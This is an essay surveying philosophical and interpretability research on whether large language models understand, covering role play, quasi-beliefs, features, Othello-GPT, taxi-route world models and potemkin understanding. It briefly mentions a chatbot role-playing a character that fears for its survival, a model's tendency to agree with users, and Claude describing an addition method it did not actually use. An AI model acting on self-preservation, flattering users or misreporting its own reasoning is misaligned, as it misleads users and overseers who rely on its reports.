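In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan worried that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make people see these models as more human than they are. He advised people to remind themselves repeatedly how the models work.

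Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the reductionist reading of his earlier paper, although Queloz and Beckmann list him among the deflationists and Fenoglio cites him for the view that such attributions reflect linguistic habit. He describes a series of increasingly sophisticated systems, starting with the model alone. He accepts that the model has knowledge encoded in it, but finds it misleading to ascribe beliefs to something completely passive. "Belief" fits a chatbot built on the model a little better, because the chatbot does something, and the word needs fewer qualifications as the systems become more sophisticated. A system that looked up the date in an archive and revised its answer when the record contradicted it would presumably be further along the series.

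Cappelen and Dever would say that the reminder is irrelevant, because a true description of the calculation is compatible with the claim that the chatbot knows the date. Shanahan's argument doesn't require the two to conflict. Even if "knows" is the right word, someone who remembers that the answer comes from patterns in text has a reason to check it when the subject is obscure. A deflationist will have the more practical worry that few people keep reminding themselves of this while a chatbot is helping them with their tax return.

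### The chatbot as an actor

In *Role play with large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. People can then say what the character believes and wants, as they do with Hamlet, without attributing those beliefs and desires to the underlying model.

Their example of the game Twenty Questions shows the advantage. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers yes or no, and reveals the object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. "It was thinking of a teapot" would be a bad explanation, because the software had not chosen an object. The earlier answers had only narrowed down what the character could plausibly have been thinking of. A newer system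 that writes private notes before it answers could record a choice there, so this objection may not apply to every product.

Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that a chatbot playing a character who fears for its survival could still do as much damage as a person who really feared for theirs.

A literalist can object, as Cappelen and Dever do, that acting itself requires beliefs and intentions. But Shanahan and his colleagues think there is only role play, with no actor behind the character who has a private agenda. This answers the literalist but weakens the comparison with acting, since a human actor still has opinions after the play ends. A deflationist may add that "role play" also ascribes a human activity to a program.

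Simon, a commenter on the blog pauldfr, raises a different doubt. He suspects that people talk about role play because they are looking for one set of beliefs for the whole model. He would instead ascribe beliefs to separate agents, roughly one for each conversation. On his view, the assistant that corrected the essay could have beliefs of its own, even though the same model produces a pirate with contrary opinions in another conversation.

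### Quasi-beliefs

People who disagree about machine minds may still want to discuss what a chatbot will do. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers them a vocabulary in which chatbots are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers uses the condition only to define quasi-belief, and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief.

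The chatbot in the example quasi-believes that the Wall fell in 1989 and quasi-desires to improve the essay. A deflationist and a literalist can both accept this and then discuss whether the chatbot will maintain its position if the professor disagrees.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that even ELIZA could be said to have a quasi-desire to learn about its user, although talking to a language model seems different in kind. The objection is fair if the term is meant to explain why language models are special. But Chalmers wanted a term that leaves open whether they are, and someone who uses it can still point out that a language model has far more quasi-beliefs than ELIZA, and more complicated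 ones.

Congdon also argues that a single instruction, such as telling a model to play a villain, can reverse its quasi-beliefs, and that the concept is of limited use if they change so easily. But a model that follows such an instruction may keep its quasi-beliefs. If a user asks a chatbot to write as a schoolboy who is sure that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, and it returns to 1989 when the exercise ends, the best interpretation is that it quasi-believed 1989 throughout and quasi-desired to play along. The objection does succeed where a model shows no steady pattern even after one accounts for the role-play. Chalmers accepts that there will be such areas, but thinks current models are consistent enough elsewhere to have many quasi-beliefs.

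Anyone who attributes quasi-beliefs to AI must also say what has them. Chalmers attributes them to the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation's history from the one before. He chooses the thread over the file of parameters or any particular machine because a company can move a conversation between machines, or even between models, while the user continues the same conversation. Congdon replies that engineers could in principle alternate between two models at every token and would probably still get coherent text, so the thread may be less of a unit than it appears. He prefers to say that AI systems "predict" and "steer" rather than believe and desire. But "steer" still suggests a destination, so it doesn't entirely avoid the problem with "desire".

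### Does the "as if" survive?

A qualification is useful only if it reaches the reader, and in academic writing it often doesn't. Lin reviews research which found that anthropomorphic language in computer science papers has increased and that news coverage of those papers amplifies it. A researcher may write "the model believes" as shorthand that colleagues understand, and a journalist may then repeat it to readers who have never heard of the intentional stance.

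Sceptical phrases can lose their qualifications too. Lin observes that "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique, and that describing ChatGPT as "a blurry JPEG" of the web compared it to lossy compression. People then repeated both phrases as complete accounts of what language models are.

The gardener's listeners know that tomatoes don't want things, and filmgoers know that Shevlin's robot is fictional, but readers have no such knowledge about chatbots. The chatbot's own text makes a figure of speech even harder to recognise, because a chatbot, unlike a thermostat, readily uses mental words about itself, as in "I understand your concern". The headlines reporting that Grok had apologised also carried no prefix.

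Chalmers's prefix "quasi-" is at least visible, but readers can misunderstand it. He means that a quasi-belief may or may not be a belief. Readers who don't know his definition could easily take the word to mean a fake belief and think the writer had sided with the deflationists. The term is a poor choice for a headline but a good one for a seminar or a technical report, where people can look up the definition.

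A writer who uses "understood" loosely can help readers more by adding the prediction the word is meant to support. If the writer says "The chatbot understood the question, and gave the same answer when we reworded it," readers know what they may expect, whatever they think about machine minds.

### More than one kind of understanding

The views so far keep the meaning of "understand" fixed and concern how seriously to take the word. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute considered changing the concept itself. They raised the possibility that enormous systems of statistical correlations are a new, non-human form of understanding. Different forms might also suit different problems, with large statistical models doing best where there is a huge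 store of recorded knowledge, and human understanding doing best where there is little data but the causes are strong and clear.

A deflationist would object that this proposal only relabels correlation as understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer did not claim that current models deserve the label, and they called for research into how the different forms of understanding work and where each fails. A literalist such as Cappelen or Dever would see no need for a new kind of understanding, just as engineers needed no new kind of walking for robots. But a robot that walks well on carpet and falls over on gravel walks differently from a person, and its owner should know this. The proposal is helpful only if somebody can describe the new kind of understanding well enough to predict when it will fail.

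### The relay jury

Queloz and Beckmann try to do this in their September 2026 account. They model the transformer as a jury whose members change daily. Each day's panel corresponds to a layer, the jurors' notes to the information that the layers pass on, and the verdict to the next token. Nobody presides or sees the whole case. They call this polyphony, after the critic Mikhail Bakhtin's description of Dostoevsky's novels as containing many independent voices.

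They reject all three camps in the debate. Their reply to the indifferentists and the deflationists is that the doctor with the surprising diagnosis needs to tell understanding from parroting, whatever she calls the difference. She might ask whether the diagnosis depends on the factors that would change the disease, whether it would survive an irrelevant change of wording, and whether it fits with the model's other answers about the same illness. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Their reply to the anthropomorphisers is that the ordinary concept of understanding assumes that a person's abilities to do a task, explain it and spot mistakes in it come from a single source. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support these abilities. One model, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then broke it.

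By their own definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when "sound circuitry", correctly brought into use by that case, controls its output. Circuitry here means internal representations, the connections between them, and the procedures that use them. It is sound to the extent that it corresponds, not by accident, to how the relevant part of the world is arranged, and the model's calculation uses that correspondence. If such circuitry controlled the output, the model would be right about as often as the correspondence allows.

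The definition makes it possible to distinguish several failures that look the same from outside. Suppose a chatbot leaves the year 1991 in the essay:

- It may contain nothing that connects the Wall with 1989.
- The connection may exist, but the essay's unusual wording may fail to activate it.
- The connection may be active but applied wrongly, for instance because the model has confused two events in the essay.
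- A tendency to agree with the user may outweigh it.
- The model may have had to answer at once, without room for the intermediate steps that would have brought the mistake to light.

A model that lacks the connection needs more pretraining, while one that has the connection but doesn't use it may need only different post-training, or more reasoning before it answers. Queloz and Beckmann therefore separate the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably the circuitry is used and controls the output. A model with deep understanding but a weak hold can produce the same patchy results as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold.

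They also warn against drawing two hasty conclusions from looking inside a model. If researchers find a sound mechanism that handles some cases but is inactive in others, they can't conclude that the model lacks understanding in those other cases, because another mechanism may handle them. Finding a crude rule of thumb doesn't show that understanding is absent either, because two rough rules, one for the size of a sum and one for its last digit, can together pick out the right answer.

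This also bears on Dennett's strategy. If many different mechanisms lead to the same correction, then "it knows the date" captures something that no simple mechanical description does, which is what Bennett's condition requires. But the same variety makes it risky to infer from a correct answer that the model will also explain the date properly or notice a related error, so the mental description may be most useful for the systems where people should be most careful about extending it.

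A literalist can point out that human brains also contain many mechanisms, and nobody redefines "understand" for people. Queloz and Beckmann accept this about brains, but reply that people's different abilities usually go together, partly because people use teaching, discussion, and pen and paper to fit their fragmentary knowledge into a whole. Models so far do this less reliably, although space to write out their reasoning helps them too. The need for a new concept therefore depends on the current state of the technology, and might disappear if models became better coordinated.

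A deflationist can accept everything in the definition and still prefer to say "sound circuitry". The definition also seems to apply to a pocket calculator, whose circuits correspond to the structure of arithmetic and control what appears on the display. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that a calculator has a very narrow kind of understanding, since people are right to trust it with sums. A model-based account treats EQUATION the same way. But most readers expect more than that from the word "understands". Unless the writer explains the new concept, they will apply the ordinary one and draw the inferences that Queloz and Beckmann warn against.

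The doctor also can't inspect the model's circuitry herself. Queloz and Beckmann suggest she can test the model on new and difficult cases, and check whether it ignores irrelevant changes in wording and responds to relevant ones. They regard the results as hints, not proof. For firmer evidence, she depends on researchers who can examine the model's internal workings, and on developers who publish what they find.

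## Whether models contain anything that does the work of understanding

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to find out how it produces its answers. Several of the arguments so far depend on what they find. The systems reply to Searle requires that something in the system correspond to the hamburger, and Hinton's argument about prediction requires ruling out the possibility that the model relies on a large collection of shortcuts. Researchers have better access to a language model than neuroscientists have to a brain, because they can record every number the model computes, change any of them, and run it again.

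Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the findings into three levels of understanding, which they assume consists in grasping connections. At the lowest level, a model has something like a concept if it connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. At the next, it connects concepts into facts about the world, and may update them as things change. At the highest, it has a compact procedure for producing facts that it would otherwise have to store one by one. Beckmann and Queloz argue that researchers have found examples at all three levels, but that the same models also use shortcuts.

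### Concepts as directions

A token's vector at each layer gives a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, often thousands. Many researchers use the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further the point lies in the direction for "furry", the more strongly the model represents the text as involving something furry. Researchers call these directions features.

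A model seems to have far more features than dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because most concepts are irrelevant to any given text, though a strongly active feature also activates its neighbours a little. Because of superposition, nobody can find features by looking at a vector's numbers one at a time. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's vectors from a much larger set of units while keeping nearly all of those units off. The few that are on for a given text often stand for something a person can recognise.

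In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, by name or as "the colored bridge in SF", or when the input was a picture of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. Claude usually said it had no physical form when asked. When the team fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude instead described itself as the bridge, with orange paint and sweeping cables.

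This edit shows that the feature can change what the model produces, but ten times the normal maximum is an extreme setting, so the edit is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversations. Researchers still debate the method. Some features don't carry over to texts unlike those researchers used to find them, and Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable results even from transformers with random parameters. But in 2025 Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes that responds to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of code that draw an eye. That range is hard to explain by which words tend to occur together. It is a separate question whether such a feature is also about eyes in the sense that the debate over grounding requires.

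### From Dallas to Austin

A model also needs connections between its concepts. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have a stored association between the two cities, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

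To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, starts with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it until people can read it. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the graph for this sentence showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more probable. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so both the inference through Texas and the shortcut contributed to the answer.

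A medical prompt gave clearer evidence. It described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt then requested one other symptom to ask about. Haiku's first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. In the graph, the symptoms led to the answer through features for pre-eclampsia. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's first choice changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. If Haiku had only matched the wording of the prompt with the wording of the answer, we would not expect features for an unnamed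 disease to link the two, or the answer to change in this way when the researchers suppressed those features.

Anthropic's researchers also traced circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out one procedure) for planning the structure of a poem and for refusing unsafe requests. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues found a circuit in the same model that compares the number of characters already on a line with the line's length to detect when a line break is due. Each of these results comes from a limited set of prompts. The graphs also reproduce the model only approximately, and whatever they fail to capture goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. A graph like the one for pre-eclampsia would give the doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example a reason to trust the model on that type of diagnosis in that type of case, but very little evidence about how it handles cardiology.

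### What a probe can find

Much of the work on how models represent the state of the world relies on a simpler tool. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some fact from a model's internal numbers. They collect the vectors that the model computes for many inputs, label each one with the right answer, adjust the probe until it reproduces the labels, and test it on new inputs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

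score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If x is (3, 2), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the score is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. A positive score means "yes", so the probe's output is that the fact holds. Fitting the probe amounts to finding a flat surface with the "yes" cases on one side and the "no" cases on the other.

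A successful probe shows that the information is in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. Anyone who knows the rules of a board game can work out the current position from a printed list of the moves, although nothing on the paper represents a board. A powerful enough probe might likewise work out the position from traces of the moves, even if the model had not done so itself. A linear probe can do much less computation of its own, but it can still pick up information that has no effect on the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz give a sceptic's comparison with a climate model, from which one could recover the jet streams although nobody thinks the model understands them.

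One check is to run the same probe on a network with random parameters. If it succeeds there too, the information came from the input or the probe's own training. In a stronger check, called an intervention, researchers change the model's internal numbers to represent a different fact and see whether the output changes to match. If the model doesn't use the information, the edit should have no systematic effect. Careful researchers also make edits of the same size in random directions, because almost any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow.

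### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of probes and interventions is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game of Othello. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Othello-GPT still produced legal moves almost every time, even in games with an opening it had never seen. The researchers had removed that opening and everything that could follow it, a quarter of all possible play, from the training data.

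Li's team trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. More complicated ones got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent, but it was unclear how much of the board they were working out themselves rather than reading from the model. Later in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues tried linear probes again, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These probes read the board almost perfectly.

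Both teams then edited the internal board. Li's team switched a disc's colour, and Nanda's removed a disc that a player had placed earlier. Othello-GPT produced moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This result answers the objection that the probe had worked out the board by itself, because a printed list of moves contains no board to edit.

Researchers have since found that the model doesn't rely on the internal board alone. Nanda's team noticed that it seemed to use the board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules are enough when few empty squares remain. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found many such rules operating in parallel, including some in units that track how late in the game it is and favour squares at the edge. Yuan and Søgaard reported in 2025 that several larger and more recent models form very similar internal boards. But Othello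 is small and involves no uncertainty, so a model that can track its 64 squares may not be able to track a larger and less certain setting, such as a hospital ward.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) challenged such results most directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Researchers had often tested for a world model, an internal picture of how things are arranged, by checking whether each predicted move was legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show how weak this test can be. The board has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and a player may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

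Researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route named an origin and a destination and then listed turns as compass directions. One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection from the models' internal states in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network.

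A stricter test gave much worse results. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the routes each model generated. Even the map for the model trained on random wanderings included streets labelled north-west that ran east and streets that would have had to pass over others. A map drawn from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

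Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed this for the model trained on random wanderings. They argue that a driver can take a bad route because her map is bad or because she is wrong about where she is on a good one. Anyone who reconstructs a map from the routes alone can't tell which was the cause.

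So they looked inside the model and computed the average vector for each intersection. By comparing new vectors with these averages, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten. To test whether the model used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were next to the same destination but required different turns to reach it. They then edited the vector at one intersection to represent the other. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model's next turn was right for the new position. This never happened without an edit, and it happened in 8 per cent of cases with randomly chosen intersections. The researchers could also read most of the street connections, and they found a separate direction-finder, a "goal compass". When they disabled it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

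Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to superposition. The directions that represent thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the model's space. In training, the routes began about nine moves from their destination, but in the map-drawing test the typical distance was 32. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

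This is good evidence that the model has a map and uses it. It also shows that a test of outputs can lead researchers to misidentify what went wrong. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after the repair, so weak localisation may not explain all the failures. Beckmann and Queloz had already argued in print that models have forms of understanding, so a replication by researchers who haven't taken that position would be useful. The models trained on shortest routes did badly on the same measurements, as the table shows.

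| Routes used in training | Legal next turns (Vafa and colleagues) | Same-continuation score (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes with hostile detours at 10% of turns (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
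| Random wanderings | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The last column is a stricter measure than the linear probe of Vafa and colleagues, which averaged over all the test cases. It supports their warning in the most important case, since the model that found 97 per cent of the shortest routes is one of the two in which their critics could find hardly any map. The random-wandering model's training data, by contrast, included many different ways of approaching the same places, and Beckmann and colleagues consider the training data the most important influence on whether a map forms.

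Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on computer-generated random games did well and kept producing nearly perfect games after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is awkward for Beckmann and Queloz, who take it as a sign of understanding that the championship version's choices depended on squares all over the board, while the other version's depended only on the squares that made a move legal. If Vafa and colleagues are right, the championship version had the less coherent representation of the board, so broad dependence alone is poor evidence of a grasp of how the parts fit together.

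The same tests also gave low scores to general-purpose language models. In a puzzle about who sits where among three people, GPT-4 always answered correctly when the clues fixed a single arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often treated them as allowing different further statements, and it scored only 0.21. GPT-4 dates from 2023. The result also comes from outputs alone, so it is open to the objection that Beckmann and colleagues raise about the taxi routes.

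In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and a partly different team found that sequence models tend to group together situations that allow the same next moves, another way to predict well without telling those situations apart. Beckmann and colleagues also found this grouping for 91 per cent of intersections in the taxi model. They argue that it can coexist with a real map, because the intersections within a group still have distinguishable vectors. The grouping even limits the damage when the model confuses two of them, since a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

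### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a compact principle comes from arithmetic. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that a small network could memorise its training examples, appear to make no further progress for a long time, and then suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this grokking, and in 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how it happens in one case.

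Researchers trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. They showed the network some of the possible sums but not the rule. It soon got every training example right and most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

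The researchers found that the network had come to represent each number as an angle. A full turn corresponds to 113, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. To add the numbers, it combines the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For these two angles, the right-hand side is (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722), or 0.750. The angle for 13 is 41.4 degrees, and its cosine is also 0.750. A similar formula gives the sine, and the sine and cosine together determine a position on the circle. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because going past a full turn has the same effect.

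The network then turns the position back into a number by giving every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle that remains after turning back by c. The correct answer, 13, leaves no angle and scores 1. But a cosine changes very slowly near its peak, so 14 scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds (five in Nanda's network). On a circle that turns 40 times as fast, 14 scores −0.61. Another wrong answer, 30, scores 0.994 on that circle but only 0.59 on the slow one. Only 13 scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

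To see how the method developed, the researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training. They disabled the trigonometric circuit to measure how well the memorised sums did alone, and disabled everything else to measure the circuit. The circuit had formed well before accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network lost its memorised sums, which had been interfering. It lost them because the researchers had added a penalty for large parameters, known as weight decay, which favours simple solutions. In their experiments, grokking appeared only with a penalty of this kind.

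Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding, because one procedure replaces thousands of separate facts and also covers cases that were not in the training data. It does show that training on examples can produce more than a table of them. But the network only added modulo 113, and the researchers chose the penalty that pushed it towards a compact solution. The circuit is also as fixed after training as the table would have been. It would not adapt to a clock with 114 positions, whereas a person who had grasped the principle would only need to be told the new number.

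### How larger models add

General-purpose models use related methods. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, uses the same 28 units in one layer for several kinds of addition. For the question "What month is six months after August?" it converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February. It adds months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers using circles suited to decimal numbers, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The researchers had expected it to add months using a circle with twelve positions, since it does represent months that way. Because the model uses the same units for each kind of addition, this is better evidence of a general method than correct answers alone would be.

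Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it to produce 95.

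People also give false accounts of how they reached an answer, so the mismatch doesn't prove that Claude fails to understand addition. But it does support Queloz and Beckmann's warning against inferring one ability from another. A model's explanation of how it reached a conclusion can't be taken as a report of what happened inside it.

### A good mechanism that does not decide the answer

A model can contain a mechanism that does a task correctly and still give answers that come from other mechanisms. Kim and colleagues in 2025, and Valentino and colleagues in 2026, found a circuit that correctly detects whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the words mean. Other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements sound. As a result, the models are more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid argument that apples are vegetations, vegetations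 are institutions, and so some apples are institutions. Rai and colleagues found a similar mix of mechanisms in models that had to balance brackets. By strengthening the reliable ones, they raised accuracy on some tasks from about zero to nearly 100 per cent, so the models already contained a working method.

Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It did so reliably, but its classifications depended partly on which actor a review named, because some names appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. When the researchers swapped the names, the classification often flipped. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews would not have revealed this.

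Interventions can also be hard to interpret. If researchers disable a mechanism and the model's answer stays the same, the mechanism may be irrelevant, or another may have taken over. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task on its own, each time penalising the use of connections found in earlier searches. They found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was essential. A study that reports a single circuit for a task may therefore have missed others.

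Venhoff and colleagues reported in 2026 that the written reasoning of a fully trained model consists of a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that the model already had internal patterns for these moves before its reasoning training. When the researchers used a simple program to choose the earlier model's next move, most of the performance difference between the two models disappeared, which suggests that the earlier model had mainly lacked control over when to use each move.

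### What the three views can take from this

Someone who holds that models literally understand can now answer "it only predicts the next word" with evidence from inside the models, as well as their good answers. In the cases of pre-eclampsia, Othello and modular addition, researchers found internal structure that corresponds to the subject, and when they changed or disabled it, the results fit what the structure represents. This evidence covers only those models and tasks, and the shortest-route taxi model is a reason not to assume that it extends to every fluent answer. It doesn't support the wider claim that models have desires and intentions, since none of these experiments looked for any.

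Deflationists can keep several of their arguments unchanged. The man in Searle's room could do the trigonometry for modulo 113 with pencil and paper and still not know that he was adding. Goddu, Noë and Thompson can say that an internal board is one more map, with nothing at stake for the system that contains it. But the experiments count against the claim that models contain only statistics about which words follow which. A deflationist who makes that claim has to explain why changing one disc on an internal board leads to moves that are legal only on the changed board. Anyone who argues that models lack the structure needed for understanding also has to say which model and which task they mean.

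For people who use mental words without taking them literally, the findings help to show when predictions based on those words will hold. Saying that the random-wandering taxi model "knows where it is in Manhattan" leads to good predictions on short rides and bad ones on long rides, for a reason that a person's behaviour would not suggest. But most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks, openly available models like Llama, or Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. Keller and Eisenmann judge that such methods are still far from explaining everything language models do. Developers increasingly include evidence about features and circuits in the reports they publish with new models, according to Queloz and Beckmann, but it covers selected tasks, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the model's parameters.

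## Whether test results show understanding

Few people can examine a model's internal activity, so most claims about what AI systems understand rest on tests. A test score by itself supports only a narrow prediction. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 95 per cent of a random sample of exam questions correctly. It should do about as well on another sample from the same exam. Someone who says the model understands the subject also expects it to cope with other tasks, such as finding a mistake in a colleague's work, and needs a reason to think success on the exam carries over to them.

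### Tests named after understanding

Some benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, have names that imply a high score shows understanding. General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, appeared in 2018 and combines nine tasks on short English texts. In one kind of task, a system reads two sentences, such as "A woman is slicing onions" and "Someone is preparing food", and decides whether the second follows from the first. In others, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a film review is positive. In little more than a year, the best systems scored higher than the human baseline, which came from people doing the same tasks. A harder version, SuperGLUE, was ready by then, and systems passed its human baseline by early 2021. Few people today would cite the GLUE scores as proof that the systems of 2019 understood English.

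Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, followed in 2020, with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Many of the questions come from exams for people. Guessing gets about 25 per cent. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, got about 44 per cent, and by 2024 the best models were close to 90. Their scores are now so close together that developers mostly use harder tests to compare them.

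If GLUE and MMLU had names like G0034 and G0035, the kind McDermott recommended, readers would have to look at the tasks to find out what a high score means. GLUE measures how well a system classifies short texts, and MMLU measures how often it picks the right answer to an exam question.

### Why exams work for people

A school exam contains very few of the questions a teacher could ask, yet people trust the result. Mancoridis and colleagues explain this trust by the limited number of ways people go wrong. A pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define haikus wrongly and write them with the same mistake. Because human mistakes form patterns like this, a few well-chosen questions can reveal them.

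The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a rule that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of texts such that any human interpretation that marks all of them correctly also marks every other relevant text correctly. For many concepts, a correct definition is enough to form a keystone.

But this is a fact about people. If a model can misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, it may pass the keystone questions and still be wrong about other haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in a Russian legend. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. This condition is slightly too strong, because the exam would also be valid if it caught every misunderstanding a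 model could have. But nobody has a list of those misunderstandings, so the objection still applies.

### Defining a rhyme scheme and then breaking it

In the study's main example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to write text in this scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When they asked about the result, it answered correctly that the words did not rhyme. A person might fail at any one of these tasks, but it is hard to imagine someone who could explain the scheme and spot the fault but not find a rhyme.

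To find out how common such failures are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the "potemkin rate", or how often a model failed to use a concept it had correctly defined.

| Task | Rate for all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
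| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

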